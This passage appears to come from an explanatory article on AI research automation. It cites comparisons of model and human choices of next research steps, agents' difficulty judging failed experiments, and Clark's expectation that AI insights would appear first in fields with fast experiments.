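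Another objection is that there are so many possible experiments that extra labour would mostly be wasted without creative judgement about which to run. AI models' judgement shows some signs of improving. The summary site gentic.news reports that when Anthropic compared choices of the next step in research sessions, the best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But these were steps within projects already under way, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also chose sensible first steps. Their judgement failed later, when they had to decide whether a bad result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

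Clark expects that if AI systems start having paradigm-shifting insights in AI research, they will have them in other fields too. He thinks this would happen first in fields where researchers can test and revise ideas quickly. Work that depends on biology laboratories or hardware prototypes would take longer, at least initially, because the experiments are slow and expensive.
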